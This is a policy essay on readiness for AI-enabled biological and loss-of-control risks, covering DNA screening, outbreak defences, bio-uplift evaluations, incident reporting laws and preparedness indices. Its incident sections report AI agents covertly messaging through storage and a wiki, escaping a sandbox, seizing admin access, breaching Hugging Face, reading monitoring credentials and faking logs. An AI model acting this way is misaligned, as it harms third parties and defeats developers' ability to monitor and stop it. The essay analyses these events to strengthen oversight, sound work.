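On 5 November 2026, the White House replaced a weaker 2024 framework with a national policy for screening synthetic DNA orders. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes the requirements in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research must buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. Suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the chemical letters of DNA), verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will write the standards and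 test the suppliers. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

The policy takes full effect in October 2027, 26 months after an executive order's deadline for issuing it. It does not apply to privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. 王 (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* that new benchtop machines must refuse jobs that a verified screener hasn't authorised, but that the rule does not cover the many machines already in use. 王 quotes Drew Endy of Stanford, who welcomes the move from voluntary to verified screening but doubts that NIST will get enough money to carry it out.

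Congress could extend the requirement to every supplier. NTI wants Congress to merge two existing bills early in 2027, with binding rules to follow within a year. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter in June calling for a legal mandate, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Holding back their own models until suppliers comply would be a much larger commitment than supporting a law.

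The European Union has no common screening requirement yet. A Council of the EU text of the proposed Biotech Act describes national rules as "divergent or absent". *EU Biotech Act*, by the law firm White & Case, explains that the Act would create screening and reporting duties that also cover benchtop machines. In April 2026, the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) still listed the Act as a legislative proposal. Britain has made mandatory screening a priority. A British analysis cited by IFP estimates that screening would bring society £3.50 for every £1 spent, a net gain of £150 million a year.

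China has the most suppliers. Its Biosecurity Law, in force since 2021, regulates biotechnology research in general. IFP lists steps towards mandatory screening in the United States, the EU, Britain and New Zealand, but for China it mentions only leading suppliers' own progress. *The Biological Weapons Convention in the Age of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2026) argues that the treaty already obliges its members, including China, to adopt controls on synthetic DNA. However, no inspectorate enforces the treaty.

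If the United States, the EU and China all required screening and every supplier there complied, their mandates would cover 69% of suppliers of gene-length DNA. About a third of the remaining suppliers would have to screen voluntarily to reach 80%. Without China, the mandates would cover only 36%, well below the level at which screening has much benefit in Sentinel Bio's model. Trade may close some of the gap. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt American standards to keep selling to American customers, and at least one German supplier has already bought better software for that reason.

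### Detecting an outbreak

If someone makes and releases a pathogen, health services need to notice quickly. A common target, 7-1-7, gives a country seven days to detect an outbreak, one day to notify the public health authorities and seven days to complete the first response. The world was much slower with COVID-19. The first known patients fell ill in the first half of December 2019, the World Health Organization learned of the cluster on 31 December, and it declared an international emergency on 30 January.

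*Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats that pandemic as a stress test that existing biological monitoring failed. *Transforming American Biosecurity* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) describes the US system as structurally unable to detect and respond to certain classes of threats. Doctors can spot an unusual illness in a single patient, but may miss one that looks like influenza until thousands of people have it.

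Laboratories can look for such a pathogen directly by sequencing the genetic material in sewage or in samples from travellers. If infections double every five days, a system that detects a new pathogen when one person in 10,000 has it would raise the alarm about 17 days sooner than a system that detects it only when one in 1,000 does. A city that already tests its sewage for known viruses could probably add broader sequencing within a year or so. The main gap is in countries with few laboratories, where an outbreak could grow undetected for weeks and then spread to every other country.

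### Masks and indoor air

Masks and clean air can protect people from any airborne pathogen, even an unidentified one, so governments can prepare these defenses in advance. In March 2020, American officials estimated that a severe pandemic would require 3.5 billion masks in a year, but the national stockpile held only about 1% of that number.

Countries have no widely used international target for how many masks to hold. If 10 million essential workers each used one disposable mask a day for 100 days, they would need a billion. With reusable respirators, they would need 10 million and some spare filters. A government could buy and distribute the respirators within a year or two, and they would keep for years. Making sure that they fit and that people wear them is harder.

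In 2023, the engineering society ASHRAE published Standard 241, which sets a target of about 20 litres of clean air per second for each person in a classroom when the risk of infection is high. Fresh air, filtered air and air disinfected with ultraviolet light all count towards the target.

Cleaner air can greatly reduce the risk of infection. In a well-mixed room where ventilation removes most airborne particles, changing the air five times an hour instead of once cuts the dose people inhale by 80%. In a common model, the chance of infection is 1 − e<sup>−*q*</sup>, where *q* is the inhaled dose in suitable units. A person with a 20% chance of infection at one air change an hour would have about a 4.4% chance at five. Hospitals could install portable filters within months, but refitting a country's schools, offices and care homes would take many years. ASHRAE's standard is also voluntary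 unless a building code adopts it.

### Vaccines and treatments

The 100 Days Mission, which the G7 countries backed in 2021, aims to have vaccines, treatments and tests ready within 100 days of identifying a pandemic threat. Britain authorised the first fully tested COVID-19 vaccine 326 days after the virus's genome was published. Scientists had studied related coronaviruses for years before the pandemic, a head start they might not have against an engineered pathogen.

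Even 100 days is a long time in a fast outbreak. If 100 people were infected on the first day and infections kept doubling every five days, 20 doublings would bring the total to about 100 million. If masks, clean air and distancing stretched the doubling time to ten days, the total would be about 100,000. A country that expects to rely on vaccines therefore also needs defences that work before vaccines arrive.

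Vaccines also take time to reach people after they are authorised. The COVID-19 vaccine rollout was the fastest in history, yet low-income countries waited more than two years for adequate coverage, as IFP points out. AI may speed up vaccine design, but people still have to run the trials, fill the vials and persuade patients to take the vaccine. For billions of people, the defence lead time is years. Treatments can arrive sooner if an existing drug happens to work, but nobody can count on that.

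### Preparing before the danger is clear

Governments could prepare more easily if they knew when a model would become dangerous. Breaking into a test network shows that a model can hack, but no single biological ability marks a similar threshold. *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, a 2026 essay by the non-profit SecureBio, instead describes a spectrum of "uplift", the extent to which a model helps people identify, design, obtain or modify dangerous pathogens or toxins.

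The first public warning came in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and said only that it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with a basic scientific background make biological weapons. Adler (2025), in *Are We Ready for a ‘DeepSeek for Bioweapons’?*, expected other developers to reach the same level within months, including some who would let anyone download their models. Adler, who once led OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities, accepted that laboratory materials might be a bigger obstacle than expected.

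SecureBio wants governments to set up a way of making these decisions before they need it. Defenders got early access to Claude Mythos Preview because Anthropic chose to offer it. When officials later worried about the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable, they reportedly gave the company 90 minutes to bar foreign users. Anthropic withdrew the model worldwide. SecureBio argues that improvising like this would be more dangerous in biology, because the capabilities are harder to measure and a pathogen spreads by itself.

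It proposes that any model the US government buys or deploys should first undergo independent biological tests, and that developers who submit to testing and fix the problems it finds should get some protection from lawsuits. It also proposes standardising the tests so that results are comparable, and giving only verified users advanced biological capabilities by default. SecureBio runs such tests, so it stands to gain from the testing requirement.

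Earlier warning would give vaccine makers and hospitals more time to prepare, but these measures all concern the model, and a model could meet every one of them in a country with no stockpiled masks. The essay leaves open who should declare that a model has crossed a threshold and what should happen next.

### From test scores to real laboratories

SecureBio combines its tests into a single score, the Bio Capabilities Index. The tests cover skills such as solving problems in virology experiments and writing code to operate laboratory machines. The index uses the same method as Epoch AI's general index of AI capability, which estimates an ability *C* for each model and a difficulty *D* for each test. The model's expected score on the test is

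1 / (1 + e<sup>−*α*(*C* − *D*)</sup>)

where *α* is how sharply scores on that test rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. If *α* is 1, a model one unit more able should score 73%. Researchers can use this to compare models that took different tests, but the units have no biological meaning, and no value of the index corresponds to a novice being able to make a pathogen.

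The index has risen steadily, and SecureBio reports that frontier models have passed its human-expert baselines. Refusals can hide part of a model's ability. On two of the tests, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions but did very well on those they answered, according to SecureBio's report on a newer model. The comparison with human experts is also rough, because they often answer only some of the questions.

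One reader of SecureBio's essay asked how a higher score would prove that a model makes a non-expert more dangerous in a real, messy laboratory, rather than just better at structured tests. *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk by a SecureBio team member, partly answers this by reporting that the team had AI-written protocols carried out successfully in real laboratories. That is evidence that the instructions work, but a trained scientist may succeed with instructions that a beginner would fail to carry out.

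Researchers can measure uplift directly by giving some people an AI model, giving others only the internet, and comparing their results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that on computer-based tasks, novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it, and beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline. The novices with AI still did worse than the AI models did alone.

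The laboratory results are much less clear. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that resemble parts of a virology workflow. AI made success on a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.6, so AI may have more than doubled the novices' chance of success or reduced it by about a quarter.

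Experts may gain more from AI than novices, because they can recognise a wrong answer and already know how to use the equipment. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview with 33 biologists with doctorates, those who had the model scored 0.64 on planning tasks, compared with 0.37 for those who had only the internet. The evaluators judged none of the plans fully viable. Nobody appears to have run a comparable trial of experts in a laboratory, although experts are probably the people AI would make dangerous first.

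These results don't show that current models are safe, because the novices in the laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, which are now several generations old. To detect an increase in success from 5% to 10% with 80% power, researchers would need about 430 people in each group, more than five times as many participants as Hong and colleagues had. By the time they finished such a trial, developers would probably have released a stronger model.

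### Possible biological criteria

A regulator who waited for proof that a model helps people make biological weapons could therefore act too late. It would be more practical to follow Anthropic's 2025 standard and apply a readiness criterion once a developer can no longer rule out that a model gives significant help. Developers already can't rule this out for some models and known pathogens, so a new criterion would mainly concern models that could help people design new pathogens or carry out more of the laboratory work.

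The table gives six candidate criteria. The thresholds are illustrative, and the dates are rough judgements for a rich country that starts now.

| Criterion | How inspectors would test it | When a country could meet it |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of domestic DNA suppliers stop and report dangerous orders | Harmless test orders from undercover buyers | 2028, if a law covering all suppliers passes in early 2027 |
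| Laboratories identify an unfamiliar pathogen within seven days and report it within one | Unannounced samples of a harmless microbe | One to two years |
| Every essential worker has a reusable respirator that fits, with filters for 100 days | Counts and fit tests at random workplaces | One to two years |
| Hospitals and schools meet Standard 241 | Airflow measurements | One to two years for hospitals, many more for schools |
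| 80% of suppliers worldwide screen orders and customers | Test orders in many countries | 2030 at the earliest |
| A vaccine is ready within 100 days | A full exercise against a pathogen that the developers do not know in advance | Unlikely within two years |

The vaccine criterion would be hard to test as well as to meet. An exercise can measure how quickly a company designs and manufactures a candidate vaccine, but determining whether the vaccine protects people requires data from people exposed to the disease. Success against one family of viruses is also weak evidence of success against another.

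Another weakness of the supplier criterion is that it can't work country by country. Someone could use the model in a country that had passed, order DNA from a supplier in one that hadn't, and start an outbreak that reached both. The hospital rule for cyberattacks could work country by country because hospitals that install updates quickly protect themselves. A developer that keeps its model on its own servers could limit the advanced biological functions to verified users everywhere until global screening improved, but nobody could impose that limit on an open-weight model.

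Waiting until all six criteria are met would keep the strongest models from the public until at least 2030 and slow the scientists who could use them to develop vaccines. A regulator could instead make wider release depend on domestic screening, laboratory drills, respirators and cleaner hospital air, all achievable by about the end of 2028. Those measures would slow an outbreak but not end it, so the developer would have to keep its own safeguards in place as long as vaccines took years to reach most people.

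## Institutional capacity and incident response

Stockpiled masks and offline backups help only if someone notices an emergency and orders their use in time. Companies, regulators and ministries therefore need institutional capacity, which is the ability to see what is happening, decide what to do, act before the damage spreads, and learn enough afterwards to respond better next time.

An institution can describe all four abilities in a plan without having any of them. *The Problem of Measuring Emergency Preparedness* (Jackson, RAND, 2008) proposes judging preparedness by "response reliability", roughly how likely a response is to work as intended in an emergency. Suppose stopping a runaway AI system takes five steps: software raises an alarm, an employee interprets it correctly, a manager answers the phone, the manager orders a halt, and the shutdown command works. If each step independently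 works 90% of the time, the whole response works only 59% of the time. Rehearsals can show which steps are weak. If practice raised each step to 98%, the response would work about 90% of the time.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI trains and tests its agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks by themselves) in closed environments. In spring 2026, many of these agents fetched software from Artifactory, a storage service on OpenAI's network. On 12 May, an agent that lacked a file left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. Other agents found the note and added their own, and they gradually came to use Artifactory as a message board.

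| Dates in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Exchanged notes in Artifactory, then used a flaw in it to reach the internet | An OpenAI team noticed some of the notes and the forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of Artifactory | Responders traced an alert to a hacking test and advised that the test could continue |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded Artifactory until it failed | OpenAI discovered the takeover, rebuilt the service and resumed its hacking tests |
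| 8–10 July | Reached the internet through another flaw and found 14 working Hugging Face credentials | OpenAI did not notice |
| 11–16 July | Broke into Hugging Face and took data | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July |
| 19–21 July | Broke further into OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI received an alert on 19 July, told Hugging Face on 20 July and told the public on 21 July |

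OpenAI had seen warning signs well before the break-in. On 27 June, two weeks earlier, its responders worked out that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network, but they let the test continue. A hacking test is bound to set off hacking alarms, which may be why these seemed harmless. When Artifactory failed a week later, responders found an unauthorised administrator account and other signs of a takeover. But the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise how significant the message board was, and the company failed to act on what some of its staff already knew.

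The agents moved much faster than the people. They first extracted confidential data from a Hugging Face server early on 11 July, eight days before the alert that led OpenAI to investigate. Within 13 hours of running their first commands there, they had administrator-level access to several groups of machines. Mission Local reports that about 700 agents joined the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that agents read 956 secrets stored on OpenAI's systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. An attacker with such credentials might be able to interfere with the monitoring.

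Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how software that uses AI to sort security alerts flagged the attack. Staff closed the flaws, revoked the stolen credentials, rebuilt the affected machines and told law enforcement, all without knowing whose agents had attacked them. The agents had spread through the company's systems over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

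On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on another company's service, and the two companies realised they were probably investigating the same attack. OpenAI blocked the hacking test that day and cut off much of the agents' network access. It reported that it had shut down all work involving the research model's family by 23 July, and it ended training and use of the main model on 25 July. On 29 July, ten days after the alert, it found and shut down one more version from the same family. A developer that takes ten days to find every running version could not be confident of stopping a model that acted to avoid detection.

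OpenAI has since adopted a stricter rule. Staff summoned by the most serious alarms are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under this rule, staff would have been expected to stop the test on 27 June, because they had confirmed that the activity was real. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring, which examines the models' written reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. Software quickly caught the smaller escape on 20 September, but stopping it took two and a half hours, which suggests that OpenAI's ability to detect incidents has improved more than its ability to stop them.

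Outsiders have had limited opportunity to check OpenAI's account. The research groups METR and Redwood Research studied the agents' behaviour, but Mission Local reports that their review covered only 26 June to 13 July. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how well it investigated the incident. The review therefore excluded the May warnings and did not judge the decision to let the June test continue.

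California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November. According to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), the lawsuit alleges that company officials admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, then refused to provide details. OpenAI replied that it had published two detailed reports and notified the affected organisations, and that every major AI company faces the same problem. The last point has some support. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Center for AI Safety) reports that Anthropic searched its own records after OpenAI's disclosure and found that Claude models had hacked into three organisations, in one case as early as April.

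### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed an "is-informed letter", which tells a particular company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic responded by disabling Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone.

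In late June, the government let Anthropic restore access for some trusted partners. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and the public regained access to Fable 5 the next day. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) links the action to concerns that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere could misuse advanced models.

Officials acted quickly, partly because one department could act alone, and the public lost access the same day. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that no other agencies had formally reviewed the action and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). A review by other agencies might have revealed that a ban on foreign users would shut out Americans too. Officials could have held one after the shutdown, during the 18 days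 the controls remained in force.

It is hard to judge how well officials understood the danger or what they learned. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the government had not made the order public. When the controls ended, Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that it was unclear what changes or assurances had persuaded officials to lift them. The shutdown may have prevented serious misuse or interrupted harmless work. Without published reasons, the next developer cannot tell what would trigger a similar order or how to get one lifted.

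Export controls are also a poor fit for an incident like the one in July. They restrict who may receive a model, whereas OpenAI's agents caused harm while running on the company's own machines during a test. To intervene, the government would have needed to know about the test and have the power to halt internal use.

### What developers have to report

Governments could learn about such incidents from mandatory reports. California's SB 53 has required them since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will from January 2027. The European Union's AI Act also requires incident reports, and since August the European Commission has been able to fine developers who break the rules.

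| Law | Deadline | What a developer must report | Would it have covered the July break-in? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days | Specified physical harm or catastrophic damage, or certain kinds of dangerous deception by a model | No, according to the state's emergency office |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | The same kinds of incident as SB 53 | Probably not, on California's reading |
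| EU AI Act and its code of practice | "Without undue delay"; under the code, five days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 for other serious harm | Serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models on the market | Unclear, because OpenAI had not released the main model |

The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) gives the RAISE deadline, and The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* gives the European deadlines.

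Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain why the American laws cover so little. SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law share one definition of a "critical safety incident", which has four categories. Three require actual harm, such as bodily injury, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke this and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A developer may be unable to tell whether an incident meets all these conditions until it has investigated.

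California's emergency office told state lawmakers on 10 August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold". Later that month, METR reported that agents had faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local. That finding strengthens the case that the models deceived OpenAI, but a regulator would still have to find a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI has since asked California to toughen SB 53 (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*).

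Under these definitions, a shorter deadline would not have helped, because OpenAI told the public the day after it linked its agents to the break-in. A shorter deadline could have helped if developers also had to report near misses. OpenAI discovered on 5 July that agents had taken over Artifactory. If the deadline had run from that discovery, a 72-hour limit would have required a report to the regulator by 8 July, three days before the agents broke into Hugging Face. A five-day limit would have left one day, and a 15-day limit would have expired on 20 July, after the break-in. Even the earliest report would have helped only if the regulator had staff who could recognise the danger and the authority to stop the tests.

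Internal use is the largest gap. Under *SB 53*, large developers must summarize for the state any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Officials can learn from these summaries what a company expects to go wrong, but not what its agents are currently doing. The EU's reporting duty applies only once a developer has put a model on the market, by which time the company may have used it internally for months. Arnold and Llerena want laws to cover unreleased models and to require reports of unexpected behaviour and security failures, even if nobody was hurt. To limit the burden, they suggest a short first notice, with details to follow after the emergency. They also note that some state laws restrict officials from sharing what they learn about internal use, which could keep the information from federal agencies.

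Reporting duties also depend on someone noticing the incident. In the spring, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it for two months to pass messages, in about 18,000 posts. The Next Web reports that outside researchers discovered this before OpenAI or any regulator did. OpenAI eventually filed a report with the European Commission, which would not say when it received the report. A regulator that relies only on developers' reports will learn least about incidents at the companies with the worst monitoring. Companies could narrow this gap by protecting employees who raise concerns, and governments could do so by giving inspectors direct access to monitoring records.

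### Rehearsals by governments

Governments have planned for AI emergencies more than they have rehearsed for them. In 2024, the US agency CISA held two tabletop exercises with companies to talk through security incidents involving AI. The exercises led to the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, published in January 2025, which sets out how companies and government can voluntarily share information about such incidents. Outside government, RAND (2025) has run "Day After AGI" exercises, in which players simulate a meeting of the US National Security Council after a crisis involving very advanced AI.

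China's leader, Xi Jinping, called in April 2025 for systems to monitor AI risks, warn of them early and respond to emergencies. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) suggests building on the safety policies that AI companies already use. The companies' pre-release tests and planned measures for each level of danger resemble the preventive stages of China's existing emergency system. Adopting the proposal would give officials a better plan but would not by itself show that they could carry it out.

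Talking through a hypothetical crisis helps find disagreements about who has the authority to decide, but it can't show whether an alarm will go off or a shutdown command will work. To test those, a developer would have to run a real agent in a safe environment, let it attempt an escape and time how long staff took to stop it. Officials would receive the incident report and decide whether to order a wider halt. No government appears to have published the results of such an exercise with a frontier developer.

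### Readiness for loss of control

Rehearsal matters most for loss-of-control emergencies, because people may have very little time to respond. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND study by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), found gaps at every stage. Governments and developers had no common way to recognise the danger, and most detection relied on the developers' own tests, with little outside checking. There were no clear thresholds for triggering an emergency response. Containment might also fail if an AI system gained control over significant resources before anyone noticed.

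Readiness for loss of control is hard to measure partly because definitions are unsettled. In *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) proposed ways to measure how prepared a country is for AI-enabled cyberattacks and for chemical and biological attacks. They considered adding loss of control but left it out because the definitions needed to assess a society's capacity "remain underdeveloped". The events of 2026 show how much the count of incidents depends on the definition used. California's lawsuit counts more than 80 losses of control in OpenAI's testing, but there may have been none under the stricter definition in the *International AI Safety Report*.

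To respond to an emergency, governments need to agree on which observable signs justify an alarm, but they don't need to settle what loss of control means. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* offers a five-level scale. Isolated incidents in deployed systems belong to level 2. Level 4 includes measurable harm and evidence that a system is strategically hiding its behaviour. At level 5, corrective measures no longer work, so a regulator would have to set the alarm at a lower level. The faked logs and the damage to Hugging Face both look like signs of level 4, but much of the scale refers to incidents in deployed products, so the regulator would also have to extend it to internal tests.

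Gruetzemacher (2026) observes that researchers have written very little about what to do once an AI system is operating outside human control. He divides the work into response (containing the system and neutralising the threat) and resilience (preparing infrastructure and institutions so that an escape does less damage). The July incident suggests what response would involve in practice.

A developer would first need a complete and current list of the copies of each model and where they run. OpenAI was still finding versions of the research model's family on 29 July. The developer would also need to remove whatever the agents had left behind. On 19 July, agents from a different internal model found key material and code from the earlier attack in a part of Artifactory that anyone on the system could read. They used these to gain administrator access, though they had taken no part in the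 original takeover. Shutting down the first model would not have closed that route.

If a model copied itself to machines outside the company, the developer's shutdown command wouldn't reach the copies. Cloud companies and police in several countries might have to find them and switch them off. Somani and colleagues recommend that governments track computing resources, which would help with the search, and that agencies coordinate across sectors and borders before an incident. Hospitals, banks and power companies that relied on the model would have to keep working without it. Customers lost a model at short notice in the June withdrawal, but nobody seems to have studied how well they coped.

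### Possible criteria for institutions

A gate for the next model could require evidence of all four abilities. The time limits below are illustrative.

| Ability | Possible criterion | Experience in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| See | In an unannounced drill, news of an agent's escape reaches someone who can stop it within 30 minutes | An OpenAI team saw forbidden internet access in May, but nobody stopped the activity |
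| Decide | The law names an official who can halt training, internal use or release, and requires published reasons within 30 days | The Commerce Department decided alone in June and did not publish its order |
| Act | A developer halts every copy of a model chosen by inspectors within two hours | OpenAI shut down the last known version ten days after the July alert |
| Learn | Investigators with full access publish their findings within 90 days, and a later drill tests the repairs | OpenAI's outside reviewers agreed not to assess its response |

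The two-hour limit is well below the 13 hours the agents needed to spread through Hugging Face's systems, but it would have to be shortened as models became faster. OpenAI would have missed the limit in September. A real halt also costs money, because it interrupts research on thousands of chips. Inspectors could reduce the cost by stopping only a random sample of the work and checking the developer's list of copies against records of which chips were in use.

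The developer would need to have passed these drills within the last twelve months, and would have to pass them again before using a model with substantially better hacking skills. Inspectors should choose the date and the type of escape so that staff can't prepare for one known scenario. A single pass would still be weak evidence, because a developer that fails one drill in five has an 80% chance of passing any given drill.

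Developers could probably meet the criteria for seeing and acting within a year, because they control their own machines, but the criterion for deciding needs legislation. The Center for AI Safety describes a bill in Congress, the Frontier Act, that would let the government suspend the "development, deployment, or internal use" of models that pose an imminent catastrophic risk. Congress would still have to fund officials who understand the models well enough to use that power carefully.

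A drill can show that people can stop a model's escape once they have noticed it. It provides much less evidence about a model that can recognise the drill, behave well throughout and hide a later attempt. The decision to permit a more powerful model would therefore still need criteria for the model itself, and developers would have to pass the drills before training and internal use, not just before release.

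## Whether readiness can be measured

An inspector can time a developer's staff as they shut down a model, but nobody can drill all the thousands of hospitals, laboratories, water companies and ministries that a country's readiness depends on. Researchers therefore often use an index, which combines facts that are easy to collect, such as the number of hospital beds or the existence of an emergency plan, into a score for the whole country. An index can't support decisions about permitting more powerful models unless countries that score well also cope well when something goes wrong.

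### The Societal Capacity Assessment Framework

Developers test their models closely but rarely examine the countries where people will use them. Gandhi and colleagues designed the Societal Capacity Assessment Framework to fill that gap, using a two-step method from disaster research. Assessors first define the outcome they care about and the underlying qualities they think influence it. They can't observe those qualities directly, so they then choose measurable indicators to stand in for each one.

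Three qualities underlie the framework. Vulnerability covers background conditions that make a society more susceptible to harm. Coping capacity is the ability to respond and recover immediately after a shock. Adaptive capacity covers policies that make harm less likely or less severe over the following years. If an attack shut down a country's hospital computers, vulnerability would affect how many patients suffered, coping capacity would affect how soon the computers worked again, and adaptive capacity would affect whether the same attack would succeed five years later.

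| Quality | Indicators for cyberattacks | Indicators for chemical and biological attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Use of the internet and online banking; share of businesses that have had a cyber incident | Hospital beds per person; infant mortality; population density; presence of terrorist groups |
| Coping capacity | Incident-response teams; number of security professionals; how widely organisations install patches | Emergency plans; stockpiled medicines; disease surveillance; training for first responders |
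| Adaptive capacity | Training of future specialists; security standards for critical infrastructure; AI-assisted defence | Screening of synthetic DNA orders; long-term health planning; AI-assisted disease monitoring |

National income, the quality of the civil service and political stability count towards vulnerability to both kinds of attack. An assessor could collect the data from published statistics, questionnaires for officials or the judgement of outside experts, and report the result as a number or a label such as "high readiness".

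The categories of vulnerability and coping capacity overlap. Hospital beds, for example, are a background condition but also help a country respond. Gandhi and colleagues considered defining vulnerability as the harm that would follow if society did nothing. This would have separated the two cleanly, but they decided it would be too hard to measure. They also call their choice of indicators provisional and leave the evidence for each one to later work.

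They suggest that developers could use the results to adjust safeguards by country, for instance by making a model refuse more hacking requests where cyber defences are weak. They don't propose that a release wait for a particular result.

### What the trial on Australia found

Gandhi and colleagues tried the framework on Australia, a country whose AI policy they knew and where they expected to find plenty of public data. The table gives some of the results, with averages for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

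| Indicator | Australia | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital beds per 1,000 people | 2.5 | OECD average 4.6 |
| Infant deaths per 1,000 births | 3.2 | OECD average 4.0 |
| Businesses with ten or more employees that had a cyber incident | 30.5% | OECD average 19.5% |
| Disease surveillance, out of 100 | 82.2 | Second in the world |
| Oversight of risky biological research, out of 100 | 50 | Second in the world |
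| Government bodies that met required cybersecurity practices | 15% | None |

For biology, they could draw on the Global Health Security Index, which publishes its component scores. They found no cybersecurity index with useful component data, and many of the figures they did find were old. The framework lists patching as an indicator, but the Australian results include no figure for it, so a regulator trying to apply the hospital criterion described earlier would lack the most important number.

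Some of the substitutes were weak. One replaced the number of security professionals with the number of open-source developers on GitHub, 1.8 million, many of whom have presumably never worked in security. Another entry compares Australia's plan for chemical and biological emergencies with a NATO standard, and its grade is a B-minus from "CLAUDE", apparently Anthropic's AI model. A gate could hardly rely on such a grade, because the model's developer would want permission to release its next model.

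Australia's cyber results also show how far an index can differ from practice. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, puts Australia in the top, "role-modelling" tier of its Global Cybersecurity Index. Yet only 15% of Australian government bodies met the required security practices in 2024. These findings could both be accurate if index scores depend mainly on whether a country has laws, strategies and agencies, because its departments can still neglect basic precautions.

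The figure for cyber incidents is ambiguous too. Australian businesses may suffer more attacks than businesses elsewhere, or they may notice more of them. If they notice more, better detection makes the country look more vulnerable.

Gandhi and colleagues gave Australia no overall score because they treated the trial as exploratory and had no baseline. They had not defined an adequate level of resilience or collected the same data for other countries. World rankings did not solve the problem, since a country with weak protections can rank near the top if nearly all others are weaker. Australia came second for its oversight of risky research with only half the available points, and it did not require suppliers to screen orders for synthetic DNA.

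Their firmest conclusion was therefore a list of areas where Australia could improve, including medical stockpiles, DNA screening and the government's own cybersecurity. A minister could use that list to set a budget, but a regulator could not use it to determine whether 15% of government bodies is enough to permit a particular model, or what percentage would be enough.

### Whether the Global Health Security Index predicted COVID-19 deaths

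Nobody has been able to test the framework against a large AI-enabled attack. The nearest test of such an index came from COVID-19, which began within months of the first Global Health Security Index's publication. NTI and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security produced the index with the Economist Intelligence Unit. It scores 195 countries from 0 to 100 on how well they can prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks, and on their health systems, international commitments and "risk environment", which includes political stability. In 2019, the average score was 40.2. The United States ranked first with 83.5, followed by the United Kingdom.

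*The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* (Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues, 2020) compared both measures of preparedness with reported COVID-19 deaths per million people up to 1 July 2020. The correlation was +0.31, so better-prepared countries tended to report more deaths, the opposite of what would be expected if preparedness had saved lives. After adjustment for the share of people aged 65 or over, the index had no significant link with deaths. It also did little to explain how quickly countries found their first case, which depended much more on how many infected travellers were likely to arrive from China.

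Many later studies found the same. *The Global Health Security Index and Its Role* (Prasiska, Osei and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 12 studies that looked at deaths. Seven found more deaths in higher-scoring countries, three found no significant link, and three found fewer deaths. One study counts twice because its result reversed after 2021.

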